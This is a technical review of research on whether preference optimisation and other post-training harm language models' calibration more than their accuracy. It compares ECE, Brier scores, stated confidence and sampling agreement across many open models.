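A tester who finds no significant change hasn't shown that there was no tax, because a small test may miss a large effect. To support a claim that nothing important changed, the tester should choose in advance an equivalence margin, which is the largest change that would still count as negligible. The usual method is to run two one-sided tests, which establish equivalence if the 90% confidence interval for the change lies entirely within the margin. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) shows how noise can prevent a test from establishing equivalence. In one of its comparisons, the average difference was only 0.3 percentage points, but the interval ran from −2.0 to 2.6, too wide for a margin of ±2.

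Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, applied this method to preference optimisation. Yuan ran DPO eight times from one SFT checkpoint of Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, using a different random seed each time. The training included a term that kept the model close to the preferred answers. Each of the three tests had 160 questions about US company filings. For extraction, the model had to pull out a company's ticker symbol, a section number and a date; for tool calls, it had to write a command in JSON, a structured text format; and for routing, it had to choose one of five labels for a request. The margin was ±5 percentage points of accuracy.

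| Task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Change in points | 90% interval over training runs | 90% interval over questions | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | 97.5% | 97.0% | −0.55 | −2.07 to 0.98 | −1.80 to 0.86 | Yes |
| Tool calls | 98.8% | 95.2% | −3.52 | −4.56 to −2.47 | −5.31 to −1.95 | Not shown |
| Routing | 93.8% | 63.6% | −30.16 | −35.65 to −24.66 | −34.92 to −25.47 | No |

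An average over the three tasks would have hidden that nearly all the damage was in routing. The two intervals also measure different things. For tool calls, the eight runs gave similar results, but the losses came from only 17 questions, so another set of questions might have given a larger drop. In routing, final accuracy ranged from 49% to 77% across runs that differed only in their random seed. A paired standard error calculated from one run would not include that variation.

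Strict string matching nearly produced a false result, an apparent collapse in extraction accuracy. Partway through training, measured accuracy was 61.6%, mostly because the model had changed how it wrote section numbers, for example giving "1" instead of "Item 1". When Yuan accepted both forms, accuracy was 98.8%. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, found a similar effect on GSM8K, where changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's accuracy from 23.2% to 56.6%.

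Singh also shows that a small net change in accuracy can hide many changes in individual answers. Two compressed versions of Qwen2.5-7B differed by 0.6 points on GSM8K, but 9.1% of answers were right in one version and wrong in the other, and 8.5% were the reverse. A report on preference optimisation should include both percentages, because the newly correct answers don't help someone who relied on the ones that became wrong.

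Yuan's study covers one small model, artificial preference data and three narrow tasks, and it tested equivalence only for accuracy. Yuan also tracked the probabilities that the model gave to correct answers, but not calibration, so the study can't show whether calibration was preserved when accuracy was. The same design would work for the Brier score, but the margin would have to be small, since raising all of a calibrated model's confidences by 10 points adds only 0.01 to its score. By the planning formula that Singh uses, an 80% chance of establishing equivalence within ±0.01 requires about 5,600 questions if the per-question differences in score have a standard deviation of 0.3 and there is no true change. Ruling out a uniform shift of 5 points requires a margin of ±0.0025 and about 89,000 questions. If the test uses a fixed list of claims, the outcomes don't change between checkpoints,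 so the differences usually vary less and fewer claims may be enough.

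## Does preference optimisation damage calibration more than accuracy?

Turning a base model into a chat model usually damages calibration far more than accuracy, when calibration is measured from token probabilities. In seven pairs of open models tested on the same multiple-choice questions, average accuracy hardly changed, while average ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.51. It is less certain how much of that damage comes from preference optimisation, because most researchers compared a base model with a finished chat model. In the few studies that isolate the preference stage, it often made overconfidence worse, but the supervised fine-tuning before it sometimes did as much harm.

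We can compare losses in calibration and accuracy on one scale if a model is overconfident in every bin, because its ECE then equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. If such a model loses 3 points of accuracy and its average confidence stays the same, its ECE rises by 3 points. Any further rise comes from higher average confidence.

### Early results from GPT-4 and LLaMA

The best-known result comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before RLHF and 74.0% after it. RLHF also considerably improved its accuracy on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model picks true answers over tempting false ones. To check calibration, OpenAI drew reliability diagrams for a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The report describes the base model as "highly calibrated" and says that post-training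 "hurts calibration significantly".

The diagrams count each of the options A to D as a separate claim, so both versions were assessed on the same fixed list. But OpenAI compared accuracy on exams and calibration on MMLU, and the exam result doesn't show whether accuracy on those MMLU questions changed. The diagrams also show only the start and end of post-training, so we can't use them to separate the effect of RLHF from that of any earlier fine-tuning.

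A year earlier, Kadavath and colleagues found that an Anthropic model trained with RLHF was also poorly calibrated. Temperature scaling, which sharpens or flattens all of a model's confidences with one fitted number, removed most of the calibration error. This suggests that the damage was mostly in the Brier score's reliability term.

In *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023) separated SFT from RLHF using LLaMA-7B, an early open model from Meta. For SFT they used either Alpaca (instructions and answers generated by an OpenAI model) or OpenAssistant (conversations written by volunteers). They measured ECE on ordinary text, on facts from Wikipedia and on MMLU.

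SFT generally made calibration worse, while accuracy stayed roughly stable. Training on Alpaca harmed calibration more than training on OpenAssistant, and the harm grew with each pass through the data. On MMLU, the model trained on OpenAssistant was better calibrated than the base model after one pass, but its calibration then quickly got worse. Three passes of RLHF on the Alpaca-trained model caused no significant further rise in ECE.

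This is some of the best evidence that preference optimisation is harmless, but the test was gentle. The RLHF stage used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra ones. LoRA may have protected the model, since Zhu and colleagues found that SFT with LoRA did much less harm than ordinary SFT. The RLHF stage also started from a model that SFT had already made overconfident, and its rankings came from GPT-4 instead of people.

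### Seven models before and after post-training

Hu and colleagues tested base and chat versions of seven models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question. Each prompt included five worked examples. The second-to-last column below gives the lowest Brier score that the chat model's ECE allows, which is ECE². The last column gives the Brier score of a constant forecast equal to the chat model's accuracy. Both are calculated from the paper's figures.

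| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, chat | ECE, base | ECE, chat | Lowest possible Brier score, chat | Constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 11.2% | 14.2% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9% | 29.8% | 0.02 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4% | 39.8% | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4% | 47.8% | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7% | 28.1% | 0.06 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
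| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1% | 32.8% | 0.04 | 0.47 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6% | 43.1% | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Accuracy rose in three pairs and fell in four, and the average change was less than 0.1 points, but ECE rose in all seven. For Gemma-3-12B, ECE rose by 51 points. The lost accuracy explains at most about 2.5 of those points, and the rest came from higher confidence.

The paper reports no Brier scores, but the lower bound implies that the Gemma-3-12B chat model scored at least 0.28. A constant forecast of 39.8%, the model's overall accuracy, would score 0.24, so someone who knew only that accuracy could give better probabilities than the model did. The model's actual score was probably much worse than the bound. If it gave 93% confidence to every answer, which would match its accuracy and ECE, it would score 0.52. The base model had almost no calibration error and should have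 scored no worse than about 0.24.

The bound also proves that the two smaller Gemma chat models did worse than a constant forecast, but it is inconclusive for the other four.

The same post-training greatly improved other skills. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, rose from 16% to 56%, and its score for following explicit instructions rose from 19% to 77%. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, accuracy rose from 54% to 63%, but ECE rose from 0.02 to 0.33. On GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 34.7% to 33.6% and ECE rose from 0.05 to 0.60. An alignment tax calculated only from accuracy would therefore be zero or negative on several of these tests, even where calibration got much worse.

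Hu and colleagues conclude that the loss of calibration "appears to be an inherent side effect" of current instruction tuning. They use "instruction tuning" to mean all post-training, so the finding isn't specific to preference optimisation.

### Following a model through each stage

*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model after each stage of the Tulu 3 recipe. It used 22,267 short factual questions from TriviaQA and PopQA, many of them about obscure subjects. Confidence was the length-normalised probability of the answer, and the paper counted the answers with a confidence of at least 95%. The numbers of correct answers below are calculated from the paper's percentages.

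| Checkpoint | Correct answers at 95% or more | Wrong answers at 95% or more | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1,445 | 63 | 4% |
| After SFT | 2,950 | 258 | 8% |
| After DPO | 4,741 | 621 | 12% |
| After RLVR | 5,482 | 852 | 13% |

The almost 14-fold increase in confident errors that Huang and colleagues emphasise exaggerates the loss of calibration, because confident correct answers also increased almost fourfold. The share of confident answers that were wrong is a better measure. It should be no more than 5% for answers with at least 95% confidence, and only the base model met that standard.

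SFT raised the share by about 4 points, DPO by 3.5 and RLVR by 2. The preference stage therefore did about as much damage at this threshold as the SFT stage. Wrong answers also made up a growing proportion of the net increase in confident answers, at 11% after SFT, 17% after DPO and 24% after RLVR.

These figures cover only the top of the confidence range. The paper gives no accuracy, ECE or Brier score for each Tulu 3 stage, so we can't compare DPO's effect on calibration with its effect on accuracy. The starting point is also uncertain, because the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, has 63 confident errors here but 38 and 23 in two other tables in the paper.

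Moon's tests, described earlier, also found that overconfidence rose during the preference stage. Tulu 3 was one of the four model families tested, so this evidence is only partly independent.

Longer answers can distort counts of confident errors. Huang and colleagues also followed Mistral-7B through SFT and DPO to Zephyr, an open chat model. Confident errors fell from 186 to 13 after SFT, then rose to 655 after DPO, while the average wrong answer grew from 3 tokens to 13 and then to 41. The researchers attribute the drop after SFT to the new full-sentence answers, in which uncertainty about ordinary words such as "official" pulled the average token probability below the 95% threshold. With a threshold of 80%, the SFT version had 1,473 confident errors, more than the base model's 1,341. The 50-fold rise after DPO is therefore a poor measure of DPO's effect.

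The Tulu 3 checkpoints are better suited to this comparison because their answers stayed short, averaging about 3 tokens at every stage. Huang and colleagues also measured the spread of probability over the model's first token, which doesn't depend on answer length. This spread narrowed at every stage, including DPO.

Another of their experiments isolates preference optimisation more directly. They ran DPO for ten passes on a Mistral-7B chat model.

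| Passes of DPO | Accuracy | Confident errors | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.6% | 1,630 | 0.282 |
| 3 | 46.8% | 1,890 | 0.324 |
| 5 | 45.8% | 2,045 | 0.354 |
| 8 | 43.8% | 2,409 | 0.391 |
| 10 | 42.9% | 2,137 | 0.410 |

The model had 1,615 confident errors before this training, so one pass made almost no difference. Further passes damaged both accuracy and calibration, but they damaged calibration more. Between the first and tenth passes, accuracy fell by 4.7 points and ECE rose by 12.8. If the model was overconfident throughout, the lost accuracy accounts for 4.7 points of the rise in ECE and higher confidence accounts for the other 8.1.

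The effect also varied between models. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, DPO didn't cause the same growth in how strongly Qwen3-8B favoured its top-ranked token. Their results show that DPO can increase overconfidence, especially over many passes, but not that it always does.

*Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) compares preference-optimised versions of four open models with copies treated further to improve their calibration. In its reliability diagrams, the DPO version is the worst calibrated. This shows that the model's calibration could be improved, but showing that DPO caused the problem would require a comparison with the SFT checkpoint.

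### Brier scores before and after

Huang and colleagues are unusual in reporting Brier scores. Each cell below shows the base model's figure first, then the chat model's.

| Model | PopQA accuracy | PopQA Brier score | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 28.5%, 38.2% | 0.182, 0.245 | 45.1%, 59.6% | 0.145, 0.188 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 31.4%, 42.1% | 0.174, 0.261 | 47.8%, 61.5% | 0.138, 0.194 |
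| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 32.1%, 42.8% | 0.171, 0.258 | 48.6%, 62.1% | 0.135, 0.191 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.2%, 43.8% | 0.168, 0.224 | 50.2%, 61.1% | 0.131, 0.172 |
| Qwen3-14B | 39.8%, 49.2% | 0.155, 0.210 | 56.4%, 66.8% | 0.122, 0.159 |

The Brier score rose (worsened) by 0.037 to 0.087 in all ten comparisons, although accuracy improved in every one. Some of the rise on PopQA comes from the uncertainty term, which grows as accuracy approaches 50% and does not measure calibration. For Mistral-7B, this term accounts for 0.032 of the 0.063 increase. On TriviaQA, Mistral-7B's uncertainty term fell slightly, so the rise in its Brier score reflects worse reliability, lower resolution or both.

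These results aren't strong evidence that post-training damaged calibration without damaging accuracy, because the paper's accuracy figures are inconsistent. Its main table shows accuracy falling by 8 to 11 points after post-training, with Mistral-7B falling from 52.3% to 41.6%. The appendix covers the same two question sets, but combining its results for Mistral-7B gives a rise from 35.8% to 47.6%. We therefore can't tell from the paper whether post-training made these models less accurate.

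Some of the Brier scores also conflict with other figures in the same table. The LLaMA-3.1-8B chat model gave at least 95% confidence to 5,302 of its 9,758 TriviaQA answers, and 97% of those were correct. This group can account for at most 0.017 of the model's ECE of 0.338, so the remaining 46% must have an average gap of about 70 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Squaring that gap and multiplying by 46% gives a Brier score of at least 0.226, but the table lists 0.191.

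The base models' scores on PopQA have the opposite fault. For Mistral-7B, the table gives a Brier score of 0.182, but the counts and ECE imply a score of at most about 0.14. Correcting either fault would make the damage look larger, but it is unclear which figures are wrong, so the exact Brier scores are not reliable enough to measure the tax.

The main table and the appendix both show a large rise in ECE for every model. In the main table, ECE was between 0.02 and 0.10 for the base models and between 0.26 and 0.40 for the chat models. Harsh grading probably doesn't explain the confident errors. Two people checked 500 of them without knowing which model had produced each answer, and confirmed 493 as real errors.

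### How much comes from the chat format

A chat model normally receives each question inside a template that marks where the user's message begins and ends. To test whether this format caused the overconfidence, Huang and colleagues gave the same questions to three chat models, with and without the template, and to their base versions. The table shows the number of wrong answers with at least 95% confidence.

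| Model | Base model | Chat model with template | Chat model without template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the template, the chat models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as the base models, so training had changed the models themselves. Huang and colleagues conclude that changes to the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but that depends on how one divides the increase between the weights and the template. Removing the template eliminated 49% of Mistral's extra confident errors, 66% of Qwen's and 85% of LLaMA's.

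The prompts weren't fully matched, although the paper describes them as identical. The base models' prompts included an instruction and two solved examples before each question, while the prompts for the chat models without a template contained only the question and a space for the answer. Some of the remaining difference could therefore come from the missing examples.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense also blame part of the problem on the conversational format. They cite evidence that instruction-tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer presented by the user. If that is right, a tester could find less overconfidence in a chat model by presenting its answers as the user's.

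### When the method changes the result

Post-training can sometimes appear to improve calibration under a different measure. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (Oh and Hwang, 2024) compared base and chat versions of seven models, including two versions of Llama 3 and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2, on multiple-choice tests of science, medicine, common sense and general knowledge.

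Confidence was calculated in three ways. The first used the probability of each option's letter. The second summed the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an option's text. The third used only the probability of the least likely token, because options such as "2.2 × 10¹¹ kg" and "2.2 × 10¹⁴ kg" share most of their text.

They also used two measures of calibration error. ECE is based only on the model's confidence in the option it chose, while static calibration error (SCE) averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy across all the options.

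With confidence based on the full text of the options, ECE fell after post-training in some cases, including OLMo-7B and Qwen2-72B on the commonsense test HellaSwag and Llama-3-8B on the humanities questions in MMLU. SCE rose or hardly changed in those cases. When Oh and Hwang used only the least likely token, SCE fell by 1% to 3% for Llama-3-8B and by about 6% for Mistral-7B on two commonsense tests. With letter probabilities, calibration measured by SCE got worse for every model on every test.

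Training that raises a model's confidence can lower its ECE if the model starts out underconfident. Suppose a base model gives 40% confidence to answers that are right 60% of the time. If training raises its confidence to 65% without changing its accuracy, its ECE falls from 0.20 to 0.05. Initial underconfidence may explain some of the improvements, since probabilities calculated from an option's text need not match the probability the model would give to that option being correct.

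Oh and Hwang treat letter probabilities with SCE as the strictest test, and conclude that alignment harms calibration. There is good reason to prefer this combination, because letters remove differences in the wording and length of the options, and scoring every option keeps the list of claims fixed when accuracy changes. But Oh and Hwang chose SCE after seeing that it gave more consistent results, so the uniform pattern is somewhat weaker evidence than if they had chosen the test in advance.

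Their prompts contained no worked examples, which may have made the damage look smaller than it was. Examples improved the calibration of base models in Kadavath and colleagues' tests, so without them the base models here may have started with larger calibration errors.

The damage varied fairly consistently between models. With letter probabilities and SCE, OLMo-7B had the largest relative increase in error on every test and Qwen2-72B the smallest. Oh and Hwang attribute this mainly to differences in training data and methods. Model size could also have contributed, and so could each base model's original error, because the same absolute rise is a larger relative increase when the original error is small.

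### Training one model in three ways

*Know When You're Wrong* held the training data constant, which comparisons of released models can't do. Besides the SFT and DPO versions of Qwen3-4B described earlier, it included one trained with GRPO. Each version trained for 1,600 steps. The figures below are averages over seven tests of reading, common sense, news classification, mathematics and trivia.

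| Version | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

ECE fell with both GRPO and DPO, although the paper's abstract says that they "degraded confidence reliability". AUROC got worse only with DPO, almost entirely because of GSM8K, the school mathematics test, where it fell from 0.773 to 0.629. Average AUROC over the other six tests was 0.812 before DPO and 0.811 after. The rejected answers for GSM8K were empty strings, so this result may be weak evidence about training on real preferences.

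According to the paper, higher accuracy explains most of the fall in ECE after GRPO. It explains less of the fall after DPO, where ECE dropped by 4.6 points and accuracy rose by 3.1. On trivia questions without supporting documents, DPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.172 even though accuracy fell by about a point.

The starting model was an overconfident chat model that had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment can't show what preference optimisation does to a well-calibrated SFT checkpoint. Comparing the finished versions is more useful. The DPO and SFT versions were trained on the same data and reached nearly the same accuracy, but the DPO version's ECE was more than three times as high.

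SFT had an advantage in this comparison because it trained the model on the kind of judgement that the mathematics and trivia tests scored. Its training data included questions asking whether an answer was correct, and those tests used the model's probability of "Yes" to that question as its confidence. This helps to explain why SFT improved calibration here but damaged it in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, where the model learned to imitate general instructions and answers. The effect of a training stage seems to depend on its data as well as its method.

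Released models also differ widely in calibration. On HellaSwag, *Know When You're Wrong* found an ECE of 0.016 for GLM-4-9B and 0.357 for Gemma-3-4B. The paper didn't test their base versions, so the gap could have arisen before post-training.

### Which models and measures are missing

Most of the before-and-after results come from open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The main exceptions, all from 2024 or earlier, are GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter class models tested by Oh and Hwang. In Hu and colleagues' Gemma results, larger models had smaller calibration errors after post-training, with an ECE of 0.66 for the 1B model and 0.48 for the 27B model. The Qwen models in the same test show no such trend, so extrapolating to models many times larger would be risky.

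Researchers have also measured ECE much more often than the Brier score, which makes it hard to tell how much resolution the models lost, and therefore how much of the damage relabelling could repair. Huang and colleagues provide partial evidence, limited to answers with at least 95% confidence. Among these, token probabilities still ranked correct answers above wrong ones better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.66 for the Mistral-7B chat model and 0.72 for Qwen3-8B. Agreement among ten sampled answers was barely better than chance, at 0.54 and 0.52, because the models usually repeated their confident errors.

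Many of these tests measure the model's confidence when it answers immediately. People often let current models reason first, which can change both the answer and the confidence. In Li, Du and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, only the confidence measured over the finished reasoning was a useful guide after reinforcement learning. A large rise in ECE on immediate answers may therefore overstate the problem for people who see only answers given after reasoning.

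There is little public evidence either way for the most widely used models, because the developers' reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed in September 2026 contained no calibration figures. Outside testers can't easily measure the effect themselves, since they have no access to the base versions of most commercial models.

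## Does the result hold when the model states its confidence?

Chat models usually state higher confidence than the base models they came from. This sometimes improves calibration on a model's own answers, because some base models state too little confidence. When models instead rate a fixed list of right and wrong answers, the higher confidence makes the Brier score much worse. As with token probabilities, most of this evidence comes from comparing base models with finished chat models.

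### Stated confidence compared with repeated sampling

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, tested five chat models that are now several generations old: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama-2-70B-Chat. They used 1,000 trivia questions from TriviaQA, 1,000 science exam questions from SciQ and 817 questions from TruthfulQA. They mainly compared the models' stated confidence with agreement among ten sampled answers.

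Tian and colleagues concluded that stated confidence is often the better calibrated of the two sources. It had the lower ECE in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set, but the lower Brier score in only 10. Which source was better depended on the measure in six combinations, four of them on TriviaQA.

| Model, on TriviaQA | ECE, sampling | ECE, stated | Brier score, sampling | Brier score, stated |
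|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.142 | 0.138 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.077 | 0.084 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.117 | 0.160 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.137 | 0.141 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.156 | 0.186 |

Stating confidence halved GPT-3.5's ECE but lowered its Brier score by only 0.004. Claude 1's ECE fell by a third, but its Brier score got much worse.

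The ECE figures in the table use the raw confidences, but the Brier scores use confidences after temperature scaling, which removed part of the miscalibration. For GPT-3.5, scaling shrank the ECE advantage of stated confidence from 0.072 to 0.021. Scaling leaves resolution unchanged, so differences in resolution account for a larger share of the remaining differences in Brier score.

After scaling, Claude 1's stated confidence still had a lower ECE than sampling (0.059 against 0.079), so its worse Brier score probably comes from lower resolution. A difference in accuracy may also contribute, because the most common of ten sampled answers isn't always the one the model gives when it also has to state a probability.

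Some prompts greatly improved ECE but barely improved the Brier score. When GPT-3.5 gave four guesses with a probability for each, its ECE on SciQ fell from 0.234 to 0.065, but its Brier score fell only from 0.214 to 0.209. Llama-2-70B-Chat had its best ECE on SciQ, 0.019, when it chose a phrase such as "likely" and the researchers replaced each phrase with the share of answers given with that phrase that were correct on other questions. Its Brier score was then 0.236, little better than the 0.25 it would have scored by giving every answer a probability of 50%.

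On TruthfulQA, stated confidence had a better Brier score than sampling for all five models. Even after temperature scaling, sampling scored between 0.335 and 0.405, worse than giving every answer a confidence of 50%. This is probably because sampling gives a confidence of 100% when all ten answers match, and temperature scaling doesn't change a confidence of 100%.

These results help in choosing a source of confidence for a finished chat model. They don't show how training changed stated confidence, because Tian and colleagues compared base and chat versions only for Llama-2-70B. They compared only the token probabilities, which were generally less well calibrated in the chat version.

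### Why higher stated confidence can help or hurt

Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared base and chat versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on three multiple-choice tests. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, then asked the model how likely that answer was to be correct. ECE based on token probabilities got worse in all nine comparisons, but ECE based on stated confidence improved in six.

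Most of the improvement came from correcting underconfidence. The base models' average stated confidence was below their accuracy in eight of the nine cases. Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest example. Each cell gives the base model's figure first, then the chat model's.

| Test | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | ECE, stated | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82%, 82% | 49%, 90% | 0.330, 0.085 | 0.080, 0.085 |
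| MMLU | 64%, 68% | 48%, 92% | 0.166, 0.237 | 0.005, 0.059 |
| CommonsenseQA | 71%, 76% | 47%, 91% | 0.240, 0.159 | 0.077, 0.115 |

The base model's stated confidence averaged just under 50% on every test, and the chat model's averaged just over 90%, although both models were much less accurate on MMLU than on ARC-Easy. Calibration improved on the two tests where accuracy happened to be closer to 90% than to 50%, so the improvement is weak evidence that the chat model had become better at judging whether its answers were correct.

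*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) used a fixed list of claims. It asked six pairs of base and chat models to state their confidence, as a percentage, in each of the four options in MMLU questions, so exactly a quarter of the claims were true. The table again lists the base model first.

| Model | Accuracy | Brier score, token probabilities | Brier score, stated confidence |
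|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63%, 69% | 0.171, 0.201 | 0.317, 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 74%, 79% | 0.123, 0.143 | 0.141, 0.250 |
| Qwen3-4B | 68%, 73% | 0.171, 0.246 | 0.418, 0.603 |
| Qwen3-30B | 81%, 83% | 0.114, 0.143 | 0.338, 0.637 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 49%, 58% | 0.197, 0.416 | 0.393, 0.695 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73%, 74% | 0.142, 0.245 | 0.447, 0.646 |

In every pair, accuracy rose and both Brier scores got worse. Stating 25% for every option would score 0.1875, and only the Llama-3.1-70B base model's stated confidence did better. The Gemma-3-4B chat model scored 0.695, close to the 0.75 it would have scored by stating 100% for every option.

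In five of the six pairs, the published ECE figures show that some of this loss is in the reliability term. This term is always at least ECE² and at most the Brier score, and in these five pairs the chat model's ECE² is larger than the base model's entire Brier score. For Llama-3.1-70B, the term was at most 0.141 before post-training and at least 0.171 after it. The figures are inconclusive for Llama-3.1-8B, the sixth pair, and they don't show whether resolution changed in any pair.

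Stated confidence lost more than token probabilities did in all six pairs, but the two aren't fully comparable. A model's probabilities for four letters can't add up to more than 100%, whereas a model that rates the options one at a time can state 90% for all four. Stated confidence also depends on the wording of the prompt. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues got figures that were on average 18 percentage points higher when they presented an option as the chat model's own answer than when they presented it as the user's.

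The same change in behaviour could produce both papers' results, although they look contradictory. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 50% for every answer before post-training and 90% for every answer afterwards.

| What the tester scores | Share of claims that are true | Brier score before | Brier score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 80% | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| All four options | 25% | 0.25 | 0.61 |

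The model has no resolution at any point. Scoring only its own answers is closer to ordinary use, since people mostly see a model's confidence in what it has just told them. But the second row applies when someone asks a chat model to check a claim, and an increase in stated confidence does much more harm there.

### Stated and internal confidence often disagree

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, tested whether the confidence a model states follows its token probabilities. They used 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, 16 base and 14 chat. On eight classification tasks, each model gave an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 10, and the researchers compared that score with the probability the model gave the option it chose.

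The average correlation across questions was 0.135, where 1 means that the two confidences rise and fall together exactly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. It was slightly higher for chat models (0.172) than for base models (0.118), but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

Calibration was worse in the chat models. The ECE of stated confidence averaged 0.287 for chat models and 0.191 for base models. The ECE of token probabilities was 0.29 for chat models and 0.13 to 0.14 for base models, depending on the prompt. Accuracy, corrected for guessing, was about 37% for chat models and 41% for base models, so lower accuracy could explain only a small part of either gap in ECE.

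However, the base models had an advantage. Their prompts contained two worked examples with middling confidence scores, either 5 and 6 or 4 and 5, which may have discouraged them from stating 9 or 10. The chat models' prompts contained a single example score of 2. Some of the difference in stated confidence may therefore be due to the prompts.

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of the weak correlation to scores that bunch together. Chat models often gave their chosen option a probability near 1 and also stated a high confidence score. When scores were more spread out, the correlation was generally higher, but the gaps between the probability and the stated score were also larger.

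Remarks unrelated to the question also changed stated confidence. Telling three models that their last answer was perfect raised their average confidence score from 8.4 to 8.8 and cut the correlation between scores and token probabilities from 0.27 to 0.13. Criticism and irrelevant sentences, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, also raised the average score. Asking the models to make their scores reflect their internal probabilities made no significant difference.

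The results were more favourable to post-training on open-ended questions, where the researchers compared stated confidence with how much five sampled answers differed in meaning. On TriviaQA, the correlation was higher in the chat model than in the base model for nine of the ten Llama and Mistral pairs. For Mistral-7B-v0.3, it rose from 0.03 to 0.55. The prompts could exaggerate the improvement, because they included example answers with random confidence scores, which base models may be more likely to copy.

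None of these correlations measures whether confidence matches correctness, because token probabilities can be wrong too. A small voting experiment gives more direct evidence that stated confidence is somewhat informative. With 16 answers per question sampled from GPT-4.1 nano, a simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% for a vote weighted by stated confidence. The simple vote used a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, so the difference in prompts may account for some of the gain.

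### When every sample gives the same answer

If a model gives the same answer in all ten samples, sampling agreement gives that answer a confidence of 100%, whether it is right or wrong. Relabelling can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones, just as it couldn't for model B.

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, drew ten answers to each of 790 TruthfulQA questions and grouped those that seemed to mean the same thing. All ten fell into one group on 40% of questions when Liu compared the letters in the answers, and on 79% when Liu used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Agreement is the same for all of these single-group questions, so its AUROC on them is exactly 0.5. Token probabilities had a slightly higher AUROC, 0.603, on the single-group questions found by comparing letters.

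To see whether post-training was responsible, Liu compared base and chat versions of Qwen3-14B on 200 of the questions, using the letter method. The base model gave ten matching answers on 1.0% of questions and the chat model on 28.5%. The average number of groups fell from 9.3 to 3.6.

The direction of this change is convincing, but its size depends heavily on the method. The letter method counts two wordings of one answer as different answers, so some of the base model's variety may be only in wording. When Liu grouped the chat model's answers with classifiers that judge whether one statement implies another, only 6% to 9% of questions had a single group. The limit on answer length also affects the result. In a test on 50 questions, the letter method put all ten answers in one group for 32% of questions when Liu cut answers off at 40 tokens, but for only 8% when the limit was 200.

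The effect also varied between models. The single-group share was 5.5% for the chat version of Llama-3.2-3B and 1.0% for the chat version of Mistral-7B. Liu followed two other models through their training stages, and the effect was small in both.

| Model | Stage | Questions with a single group | Average number of groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | Base | 0% | 9.28 |
| | After SFT | 1.5% | 8.63 |
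| | After DPO | 4.0% | 8.01 |
| Tulu 3 | Base | 0% | 9.46 |
| | After SFT | 0% | 9.02 |
| | After DPO and RLVR | 0.5% | 9.31 |

Liu's claim that DPO is the main cause seems too strong, because the rise from 1.5% to 4.0% in Zephyr amounts to five questions, and SFT reduced the average number of groups by as much as DPO did. In Tulu 3, answers became slightly more varied after SFT.

TruthfulQA is also an unusually hard test for sampling agreement, because its questions invite common misconceptions. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) expected models to be less well calibrated on it and used other questions. They sampled 50 answers to each question, which covered trivia, facts or mathematics, and took the share with the most common meaning as the model's confidence. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without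 reasoning first, while many chat models were overconfident.

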